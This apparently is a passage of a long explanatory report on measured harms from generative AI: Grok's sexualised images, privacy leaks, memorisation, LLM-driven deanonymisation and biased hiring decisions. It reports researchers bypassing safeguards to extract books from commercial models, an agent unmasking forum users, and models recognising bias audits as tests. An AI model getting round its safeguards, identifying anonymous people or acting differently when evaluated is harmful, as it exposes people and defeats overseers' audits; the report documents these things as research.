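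Several countries temporarily blocked Grok, and others opened investigations. In Britain, Ofcom, the communications regulator, began one on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the investigation was still open in October, when Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties to protect people from illegal content. Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate images people make in the standalone Grok service, because British law doesn't cover that kind of generation. The law does apply when people share these images on X.

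The European Commission had not announced a decision in its own investigation by early December 2026. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. One of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. A European ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the week her article was published. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators do not enforce the existing ones.

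### Reports of AI-made child sexual abuse material

The two most cited sets of figures on AI-made images of child sexual abuse come from organisations that count very different things. One of these, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), collects reports that American technology companies must file by law. It received 67,000 reports connected with generative AI in 2024 and more than a million in 2025.

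Most of that increase came from scans of AI training data, not from people making images with AI. Bloomberg News reported in January 2026 that Amazon had filed the vast majority of the 2025 reports after scanning material it had collected to train AI models. The scans looked for matches with known abuse images, so these reports mostly concern images that already existed. Finding and removing them is valuable, since a generator trained on such images could learn to imitate them. But the national total also depends on which companies scan their data and how carefully they do it.

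Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. This is much better evidence that offenders are producing more, because people checked each video. The count still depends on where the analysts look, and it covers only what offenders put online. Indicator reported that the foundation also found sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok's app.

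Image and video generators made this material, not language models. Many chatbots now include such a generator, so the distinction matters less to victims than to developers, who need different safeguards for pictures than for text. For example, filters that look for abusive words may miss a politely worded request to alter a photograph.

### Effects on the people targeted

Publishing a sexual image of a real person without consent is itself an injury, so people were hurt in the Grok case. How badly it affected them is much less clear, because the estimates counted images and did not follow up the people in them. Hartmann and colleagues cite research linking online abuse to worse mental health, violence and members of marginalised groups falling silent, but that research concerns abuse in general.

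Few studies have directly examined how AI-made abuse affects its targets, so it is unclear whether it hurts them more or less than similar abuse made without AI. A fake image might hurt less than a stolen real one because the victim can deny it, or just as much because nobody believes the denial. AI also widens the group of possible victims to anyone with a photograph online, which a study of how badly each victim is hurt would miss.

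### Whether people now see more hate

Language models can produce hateful text in large quantities. In an earlier project that Kath and colleagues describe, researchers used GPT-3 to write a dataset of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups, much of it subtle enough that human raters struggled to agree on it. Critics often argue that such easy generation will greatly increase the amount of hate online. But hateful text was already plentiful, and people read only a fraction of what others post. Generated text will increase how much hate they see only if it gets past moderators and appears in their feeds.

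Platforms strongly influence how widely toxic content spreads. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced how long they spent there and how many adverts they saw. They also cite evidence that hostility towards an opposing group is the best predictor of whether people share a post. A platform that ranks posts by engagement may therefore spread hate widely, whether a person or a model wrote it.

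Studies find that toxic speech has risen on some platforms in recent years. But platforms also dismissed moderators and relaxed their rules in that period, which would have increased visible hate even without language models. There is also little evidence in chat logs that people are mass-producing toxic content, since non-sexual toxic requests make up less than 1% of messages in WildChat. A few dedicated propagandists could still produce a great deal with private copies of open-weight models, which no chat log would record.

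There is good evidence that making content easier to generate increases visible abuse in the case of sexualised images on X, where one company controlled both the generator and the platform, but the claim remains unproven for hateful text. Researchers could test it by sampling the posts people saw over several years and identifying the model-written ones, but they would need data that platforms have become less willing to share. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the problem of AI-made sexual images on the platform extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked research on it by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch.

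## Intrusions on privacy

A language model can repeat private details from its training text or infer details that nobody stated. Chatbots also collect private information, because people tell them about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and the companies that store these conversations sometimes leak them. The leaks have exposed by far the most people, although they come from ordinary security failures and badly designed sharing features.

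### Memorised training text

During training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge number of passages, mostly by picking up general patterns. But no pattern in English predicts the digits of a particular person's phone number, so a model can predict them only by storing them. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines memorisation as encoding specific training passages in a model's parameters, so that the model gives them a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output such a passage.

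The usual test takes 100 tokens of known training text. Researchers give the model the first 50 and count a success only if it produces the other 50 exactly. This is a demanding standard, because the probabilities of the separate tokens multiply:

0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5%

0.99⁵⁰ = 61%

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 will almost never reproduce the passage on a single attempt, while one that gives each a probability of 0.99 usually will. But an attacker can try many times, and with a 0.5% chance per attempt, about 135 attempts give an even chance of seeing the passage. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a newer measure that estimates how many queries an attacker would need.

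Passing the test doesn't always prove that a model memorised the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that some passages are easy to predict anyway, and that a capable model will copy any text already in the request. In one such case, models reproduced passages from outside their training data at essentially the same rate as passages from inside it. The paper therefore recommends testing both kinds and comparing the results. Similarly, a chatbot that supplies a plausible phone number for someone may have invented it. An invented number could cause trouble for whoever owns it, but it reveals nothing about the training data.

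Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that outsiders could extract hundreds of exact training passages, some of them rare and sensitive, from a language model just by querying it. Later studies, also reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, found that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise a passage more readily when it appears many times in the training data. Among related languages, those with less text available tend to show more memorisation, so people who write in them may be at greater risk. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT, despite training meant to prevent this.

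Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and measured how much of a book each reproduced in long, nearly exact stretches. For the first Harry Potter novel, the figures were 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1. The researchers had to bypass safeguards to extract any text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but a direct request was enough for Gemini and Grok.

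These figures come from single runs with different settings, so they can't be used to rank the models. The researchers also mostly chose books that an open-weight model was already known to have memorised heavily, but most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books still recovered 10% of the text or less.

Books are a poor guide to how much personal information a model holds, because a famous novel appears on the web in many copies and excerpts, whereas someone's home address may appear only once. But the experiments show that safeguards at four leading companies failed to stop models from reproducing memorised text, and those safeguards would have to protect addresses too. Ahmed and colleagues told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing, by which time the method still worked on some of the systems.

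Whether a model "contains" what it has memorised is also a legal question. A German court has ruled in a copyright case that memorised text inside a model can be an infringing copy, regardless of what the model outputs, though the ruling is under appeal. If courts applied the same reasoning to personal data, people could ask developers to delete details that are spread across billions of parameters and hard to remove.

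The extraction studies provide the lowest level of evidence, since they show that a model can reveal memorised text but do not track what happens to the people whose details it reveals. The model may often add little harm, because much training text comes from public web pages, where someone who wants an address can usually look for it with a search engine. The standard test also gives the model half of the passage, which a stranger looking for the address would not have. Memorisation adds most to the risk when the original page has disappeared, because deleting a page does not remove its text from a model that has already learned it.

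### Guessing facts from ordinary writing

People reveal a lot about themselves without meaning to. Someone who complains online about late trams, a daughter's exams and a mortgage has given clues to their city, age and income. A patient reader could put these clues together, but few people have had their posts read that closely.

Robin Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models could infer attributes such as location, occupation and income from text with high accuracy. A later system, AutoProfiler, extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. Staab and colleagues argued that the models relied on signals a skilled investigator would also notice, so the main change was the lower cost.

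Inferring a person's attributes doesn't by itself identify them, since thousands of people may share a city, job and income. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied the further step of linking an account to a real person. For Hacker News, a technology forum, they took 338 accounts whose owners had publicly linked to their profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent with web access then tried to find each owner. The researchers didn't try to unmask anonymous users of Hacker News or of the discussion site Reddit.

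Two measures describe the result. Recall is the share of people whom the method correctly identifies, out of all those it could have identified. Precision is the share of its guesses that are right. The agent named the right person for 226 accounts and the wrong one for 25, and made no guess for nearly all the others:

recall = 226 ÷ 338 = 67%

precision = 226 ÷ (226 + 25) = 90%

Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or $1.50 to $6 per correct identification. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work.

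Limiting a method to high-confidence guesses usually makes it more precise, but it then identifies fewer people. To measure this trade-off on more accounts, the researchers built a second system that compares profiles in a fixed collection. They set it to make one wrong guess in a hundred and compared it with an older statistical technique that does not use language models.

| Task | Candidate accounts | Recall of older technique | Recall with language models |
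|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's account on Hacker News | about 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Match a Reddit user's posts in different film forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |
| Match a Reddit user's earlier and later posts | 10,000 | close to 0% | about a third |

The film task was hard because the system could use only people's opinions of films, and nearly half of the users had only one film in common between their two sets of posts. People who wrote more were much easier to match. When one in ten of its guesses was allowed to be wrong, the system matched 3.1% of users with one film in common, but 48.1% of those with ten or more.

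The system could also still identify many users as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it matched 68% of LinkedIn users to their Hacker News accounts among 1,000 candidates, and 55% among 89,000. Extending the trend gives about 45% among a million, though nobody has tested that.

### How far the deanonymisation results can be trusted

People who link their forum account to their professional profile are not trying to hide, so they probably reveal more in their posts than someone who uses a false name for protection. Removing the direct identifiers doesn't change that. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high for this reason. The Reddit tests have a different weakness. They split one account in two, but a person who keeps two separate accounts may write quite differently on each.

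The Hacker News and Reddit posts may also have been in the models' training data. The researchers think LinkedIn profiles are less likely to have been included. They also found that giving a model more time to reason improved its results, which memorization alone would not explain.

One test did involve people whose identities had been concealed. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. The researchers ran their agent on 33 who had discussed their past research, and it named 11. They checked the details by hand and judged 9 of these names to be right, but had no list of true names to confirm this. Another researcher had earlier identified 6. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because a description of a project can lead to a published paper with the author's name on it.

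Language models have had less success with other kinds of text. In research that Lermen and colleagues cite, even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. Some anonymous writers had also been exposed without language models before this study. Economists recovered the internet addresses behind 66% of posts on an anonymous job forum by exploiting a flaw in how the site generated usernames.

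### Why a method that is 99% accurate can be mostly wrong

In the main experiments, everyone the system looked for had an account among the candidates. Someone searching in practice rarely knows whether this is true. If most of the people or accounts checked have no true match, even a small error rate can produce more wrong matches than right ones.

Suppose a government has a list of activists and wants to find their accounts among a million on a social network. Its method correctly flags 45% of the activists' accounts. It is also 99% specific, which means that it correctly leaves alone 99% of the accounts that belong to other people. The results depend heavily on how many of the million accounts belong to activists:

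| Activists' accounts | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 9,999 | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 450 | 9,990 | 4.3% |
| 100,000 | 45,000 | 9,000 | 83% |

With 1,000 activists' accounts, about 96% of the people flagged would be innocent of whatever the government suspected. To reach 99% precision, the method could make only four or five wrong matches, which would require a specificity of about 99.9995%. A claim of "99% accuracy" can refer to either precision or specificity, and in this example 99% specificity would still produce thousands of wrong matches.

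Lermen and colleagues examined the problem with a formula for precision when only some of the people searched for have a match:

precision = πR ÷ (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a matching account among the candidates, and R is recall. W is the share of people with a matching account whom the method links to the wrong one, and F is the share of people without a matching account for whom it names an account anyway. The researchers estimated that a simpler version of their system would still find 9% of true matches at 90% precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

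The estimate depends on an error rate too small for the experiment to measure. In a search for 10 million people, of whom 1,000 have a match, the system would find 90 of them, and at 90% precision it could make only 10 wrong guesses, or about one per million people. But the researchers tested only about 5,000 people with no match, so even if the system made no mistakes on them, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06%. Among 10 million people, that would mean about 6,000 wrong guesses and a precision of 1.5%. The paper presents its conclusion about rare matches as a conjecture, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

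Base rates offer less protection against someone with a single target. A stalker who gets a list of ten possible accounts can read them all and pick out the right one from details only an acquaintance would know. A harasser may not bother to check, in which case a wrong match harms a stranger.

The research found a large uplift over the older technique, so it proves more than a simple demonstration would. But no one in the study was hurt. The researchers withheld the names and did not release their code.

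### Stalkers, harassers and states

Lermen and colleagues list stalking, surveillance of dissidents and doxxing (publishing someone's identity or address so that others can harass them) among the possible uses of deanonymisation. Documented cases are rather different. In the best-known criminal case, a Massachusetts man pleaded guilty in 2025 to cyberstalking a university professor. According to federal prosecutors, he gave her home address and other personal details to chatbots that posed as her and invited users to her home.

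This is evidence that a real person was hurt and that language models played a part. The stalker already had her details, so the models did not uncover anything. Stalkers have long done much the same with fake dating profiles and classified adverts. The chatbots let him impersonate her to any number of strangers at any hour without writing the replies himself. How much this added to the danger she was in depends on how many of those strangers he would have reached without chatbots.

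The evidence about states is mostly of attempts. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described banned accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help drafting a proposal for a system to track the travel of Uyghurs and other people whom the authorities considered high-risk. The request shows that someone wanted to build such a system, but not that anyone built it or that the model would have improved it. Police in many countries could already monitor travel and social media before chatbots existed.

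Chatbots that accept pictures can estimate where someone took a photograph, which could help a stalker find a victim who has moved away. That ability alone is first-level evidence. To show harm, an investigator would need to establish that a stalker used a chatbot to locate a particular person and couldn't have recognised the place or found it with an ordinary image search.

Such proof will often be missing even when the harm is real. People whose anonymous accounts are exposed see the result but not the tool, and they may blame a friend or a careless post. AI companies may not notice either. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about detecting deanonymisation, because it can be split into summarising, searching and ranking, which each look like normal requests. They suggest that social networks could make bulk collection harder by limiting how fast outsiders can download posts and watching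 for automated copying. This would do little for people whose posts have already been copied.

### Conversations in search results

Most chatbot users are in more danger from a leak of their own conversations than from a model inferring private information about them. In 2025, two of the largest chatbots exposed conversations through a common website feature, a button that creates a link for sharing.

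ChatGPT let users make shared conversations discoverable by search engines. In July, the first reports described thousands of them in Google's results. CPO Magazine puts the early count at about 4,500, including discussions of sensitive medical issues and confidential business contracts. Some chats held enough detail to identify people. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* later described a much larger collection, and OpenAI did not dispute the figure. The company withdrew the option, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Morris, 2025, *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google*).

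Elon Musk used the episode to promote Grok as an alternative. Within weeks, Forbes (2025) found that Grok's share button did the same thing with less warning. Every shared conversation got a web address that search engines could list, and users were not told. Google estimated that it had listed more than 370,000 of them. Fortune (2025) noted that Meta's AI app had a similar feature, which published chats to a public feed, and that many users did not realise strangers could see them.

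These counts are probably more reliable than most figures for privacy harm, because anyone could look up the pages. But they measure conversations rather than victims. One person may have shared twenty, and many chats were harmless. Some ChatGPT users also chose to make theirs public, so the number of people exposed against their wishes must be lower than the total, perhaps much lower.

### Breaches of chatbot apps

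The largest leaks since then have come from smaller companies, many of which sell access to other developers' models. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, published in January 2026, describes Chat & Ask AI, an app that lets users choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The app had left its database open to outsiders, and the files held each user's complete, timestamped chat history. People had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly and had asked it to write suicide notes.

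In February, American senators revealed that Miko, which makes talking toys, had left recordings from conversations with children in an unsecured database, according to the OECD's *AI Toy Maker Exposes Children's Conversations in Data Breach* (2026). In April, a breach at a site that offers sexual AI companions exposed users' prompts, links to the images they had generated and a few social media usernames, according to Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach*. In October, researchers at Cybernews found an open storage area belonging to 302.ai, a company that provides access to AI models, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026).

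| Reported | Service | Amount exposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | ChatGPT | About 100,000 conversations | 404 Media |
| August 2025 | Grok | More than 370,000 conversations | Forbes |
| January 2026 | Chat & Ask AI | 300 million messages from more than 25 million users | 404 Media |
| February 2026 | Miko | Thousands of audio responses | OECD |
| April 2026 | My Lovely AI | Data on more than 100,000 users | Have I Been Pwned |
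| October 2026 | 302.ai | 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs | Tech Times UK |

The rows can't be added together because their units differ (conversations, messages, recordings, users and files). A large headline number can also be uninformative, as in the 302.ai leak, where chat logs made up less than 1% of the files. The figures for Chat & Ask AI come from one independent researcher, who analysed a sample of 60,000 users and a million messages. The reported totals average about 12 messages per user, which is believable, but the sample can't confirm them.

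It is also unclear whether anyone saw the data, except where journalists or researchers read it themselves. Nobody confirmed malicious access to the 302.ai files. Outsiders can't tell whether an open database caused only worry or gave a blackmailer material that could do harm for years.

The security company Dragos found a way to tell whether someone was reading stolen prompts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the company's researchers sent AI services two million prompts containing decoy data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login details for an empty account. If anyone tried the login, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read. At least three providers showed signs of a breach. Moore also reports that some services ignored settings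 meant to stop them from storing prompts.

OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to many such providers, responded in November by removing three of them. It also stopped labeling 125 of its listed services with a promise that prompts would not be routinely stored. It said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. A customer in this market may never learn which company handled a request or whether that company kept it.

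The Dragos study is stronger evidence than an open database because it shows that outsiders obtained prompts and tried to profit from them. Because the decoys belonged to no one, the study doesn't show that a customer lost anything. The leaks prove exposure on a large scale, the third of the five levels. Having a stranger read one's messages would itself be an injury, but nobody knows how many of the 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI this happened to.

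None of these leaks was misuse of a language model, and companies lost customers' data long before chatbots. The technology may still have contributed to the harm if people told chatbots things they would not otherwise have written down. People once split their worries among search engines, doctors and friends, and a search for "divorce lawyer" reveals less than a page explaining why someone wants one.

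### The Italian fine against OpenAI

The best-known European case about privacy and chatbots began on 20 March 2023, when a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other users' conversations, as PPC Land recounts. The leak affected about 440 people in Italy, according to Gupta (2024), in *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, briefly banned ChatGPT and opened an investigation that soon went far beyond the leak.

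In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's privacy watchdog, announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the main finding, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's personal data without an adequate legal basis and without properly informing them. The Garante also found that the company had failed to report the leak to it, had no system for checking users' ages and had not run an information campaign it had ordered earlier. It required OpenAI to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media.

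In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the decision imposing the fine, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, jurisdiction. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the leak, and the Irish regulator recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision.

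The Garante argued that it could still punish violations committed before that date. The court disagreed, holding that a pending case must move to the new lead regulator regardless of when the violations took place. Other national authorities had already sent their files to Ireland.

The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that the fine may have been disproportionate, since it came close to the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, a company criticised for mass surveillance of faces, but that the underlying findings are difficult to contest. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, to take up those findings. On 4 December 2026, the commission published its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), which says it has been in contact with several global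 technology companies about AI agents and the training of models.

Italy's fine against OpenAI and its annulment are both weak evidence about whether anyone was harmed. A regulator can punish a company for breaking the rules on personal data without showing harm, and most of the Italian findings concerned what OpenAI had failed to explain, check or report.

### Why privacy harm resists counting

People whose chat history has leaked may never find out, whereas fraud victims usually discover that their money is gone. If an employer rejects them or a stranger threatens them a year later, they have little chance of tracing it to the leak. The FBI accepts complaints about breaches of personal data, but people can't report a breach they haven't heard of. Companies may not know about a breach either, or may prefer not to disclose it. The Garante faulted OpenAI for failing to disclose a breach, and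 many of the leaks above became public only because outsiders looked for them.

Harm can also occur without any leak. A person who learns that models can link accounts to names may stop posting about an illness or an abusive employer. Counts of breaches would not include this loss, and researchers would have to find out what people had decided not to write in order to measure it.

Courts disagree about whether exposure by itself is an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), 8,185 people had credit files that wrongly marked them as possible terrorists. The US Supreme Court allowed only the 1,853 whose files had gone to other businesses to claim damages in federal court, ruling that a mere risk of future harm was not enough for the rest. The European Union's Court of Justice took a broader view in a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency. It held that a well-founded fear of misuse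 can itself be damage.

The difference matters for a leak like the one at Chat & Ask AI, where millions of people's messages were open to anyone who looked, but only one person is known to have read any. An American court applying the *TransUnion* rule might find that very few of those users had suffered an injury it could compensate. A European court could recognize an injury to every user who proved a reasonable fear that someone else had read their messages.

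## Unequal treatment and widening inequality

People who say that language models entrench inequality may mean that models judge some people unfairly, that they work worse for some people than for others, or that the spread of models widens gaps in income and opportunity. Each can be true without the others. A model might rate every job applicant fairly but handle Telugu badly, and a tool that works equally well for everyone might still eliminate one group's jobs. The evidence is strongest on how models judge people, because anyone with access to a model can test this. Effects on income take years to appear, and incomes also change for many other reasons.

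### How a paired-résumé audit works

Economists first used paired résumés to test human employers. In an American experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts with fictitious applications under typically White or typically Black names. Applications with White names received 50% more callbacks. The two groups of applications were otherwise alike, so the names must have caused the difference.

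Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name, matched them to 6,006 real job adverts and asked each model whether to call the candidate, yes or no. Each model judged 24,024 pairs. Only the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers reveal a bias. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, 953 of these favoured the White name and 443 the Black one:

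(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1%

GPT-3.5 called back White candidates 2.1 percentage points more often than Black candidates, although it treated both candidates alike in 94% of pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. Most of the later models also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

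### The four-fifths rule

American regulators usually compare groups with a ratio instead of a difference:

selection-rate ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the comparison group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates is initial evidence of discrimination. An employer with a lower ratio has to show that its selection method is relevant to the job (*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026). In the 2004 experiment, employers called back about 6.5% of the Black applicants and 9.7% of the White ones, a ratio of 0.67, which is well below the threshold.

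Whether GPT-3.5's gap of 2.1 points would break the rule depends on how selective the employer is:

| Callback rate, White names | Callback rate, Black names | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9% | 0.96 |
| 25% | 22.9% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 7.9% | 0.79 |

The gap would probably not stay at 2.1 points as the callback rate fell, so an employer that interviews one applicant in ten needs an audit conducted at that rate. The ratio is also unstable in small samples. If a firm interviews 3 of 20 White applicants and 2 of 20 Black applicants, the ratio is 0.67, but interviewing one more Black applicant would raise it to 1.

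### Why audits disagree

Gao and colleagues think the reversal came from changes in how developers train models to behave. That is plausible, but other audits of recent models have found almost no bias in either direction. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to judge job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. The models shortlisted 56% of job applicants, with a racial gap of only about 0.2 percentage points.

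The same audit found that models often identify this kind of test. When Vohra and Ravikiran presented identical applications side by side under names from different racial groups, the models ranked them equal every time and, when asked later, usually described the task as a check for bias. They also ranked applicants equal when the only difference was a hobby, so the ties don't show whether a model is biased. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to mix applications of different quality. In those rankings, being listed first helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did. The hiring rankings were precise enough to rule out a racial penalty as large as one reported in earlier research, but the rankings of borrowers and patients were not.

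Results also depend on what the model has to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. For GPT-4o-mini, the difference was $899.

Part of that gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones, because people often describe men and women that way. When both versions had the same adjectives, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. A model that rewards "decisive" could disadvantage women even if it ignored their names, because their references may not include that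 word.

Keita and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. One compared three tasks and found the most bias in salary negotiation advice and almost none in answers to standard test questions. In another, instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the researchers added realistic context, and Black and female candidates gained up to 12 points in interview rates. In a third, a GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones.

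Bias also depends on the type of system, so a company that buys résumé-screening software can't rely on an audit of a chatbot. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated software that uses language models to search résumés for the best matches to a job. Some of these systems discriminated significantly, especially against Black men.

Bias can also appear when a model only summarises information and makes no decision. In 2025 Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took real case notes on 617 people receiving social care, swapped the gender in each and had models summarise both versions. Summaries from Google's Gemma used stronger terms for men's health problems than for women's, while those from Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council that relied on biased summaries to allocate care by need could give a woman less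 help than a man with the same notes.

### Prejudice against a dialect

Most audits signal race with a name, but people also reveal their background in how they write. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested models by giving them texts in African American English and standard American English and asking for judgements about the speakers. The models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, the models were also more likely to convict these speakers and to sentence them to death.

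Yet when researchers mentioned race openly, the same models described African Americans fairly positively. Larger models and those trained on human feedback showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice. Developers had apparently taught the models to avoid offensive statements without removing the associations behind them.

These tasks were artificial, since courts don't sentence people based on social media posts, and the models are now old. But *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the hidden bias persists and grows when a model compares two texts directly, as it might when ranking cover letters. A model could therefore pass an audit based on names and still mark down applicants for their dialect. Naming the dialect made the bias worse, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues had found. Further training that taught models to score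 both dialects alike reduced the gap.

### Whether people follow a biased model

Employers often say that a person makes the final decision. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this protects candidates from biased AI recommendations. The 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview for jobs such as nurse practitioner or housekeeper, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

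The 90% comes from the most extreme condition, in which the AI recommended only White or only non-White candidates. People also followed milder bias modelled on real systems, and hiring experience made no difference. The candidates were similarly qualified, so participants gave up little by accepting the advice. They might have resisted if the AI had preferred a clearly worse candidate. Participants who first took a test of unconscious bias selected candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job 13% more often.

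Evidence from a working recruitment site is more encouraging about human judgement. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) compared candidate lists that recruiters compiled by searching the site's database with lists from automated matching. The recruiters' lists were fairer by gender, and more deliberation made the results fairer. The two studies are compatible, because Kaya's recruiters searched for themselves, while the participants in the experiment had the AI's choices in front of them. A reviewer who sees a recommendation first may provide much less protection than the employer assumes.

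### The lawsuit against Workday

The best-known legal case about automated hiring decisions is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to thousands of organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its software. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some rejections allegedly arrived within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

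The judge dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the plaintiffs argue disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. In 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group, which required meeting only a "low bar" (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 the judge ruled that the federal law on age discrimination lets job applicants bring disparate impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). These rulings do not settle whether the software discriminates.

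Workday asked the court in November 2026 to stop applicants from suing as groups, and a hearing will follow in March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the available data did not include it. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

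This can't show that the features had no effect, although it looks like the comparison group that studies of AI harm usually lack. People who sue over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used, and most applications fail anyway. BIN 1230 cites testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or one for every 13 applications. Mobley's record is weak evidence for the same reason. Someone with a 2% chance at each of 100 jobs would be rejected from all of them about 13% of the time. A better test would compare how often similar applicants of different ages and races succeed with and without the features.

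The case may also have little bearing on language models, because the disputed features match résumés to job adverts and find past applicants, which older software can do. But it illustrates a danger that applies to any widely used screening model. Human prejudice varies from one employer to the next, so an applicant whom one recruiter dislikes can try elsewhere. If hundreds of employers use the same biased model, the applicant may face the same bias at every one.

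### Who gets a worse service

Models generally work best in the kinds of language that dominate their training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. One cause is that toxicity filters remove it disproportionately. Developers then improve a chatbot's behaviour using reward models, which score replies in place of human raters. The reward models tested were about 4% less accurate on average with text in the dialect, and they steered conversations towards mainstream English. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small or older models and found that they did not use the dialect as native speakers do.

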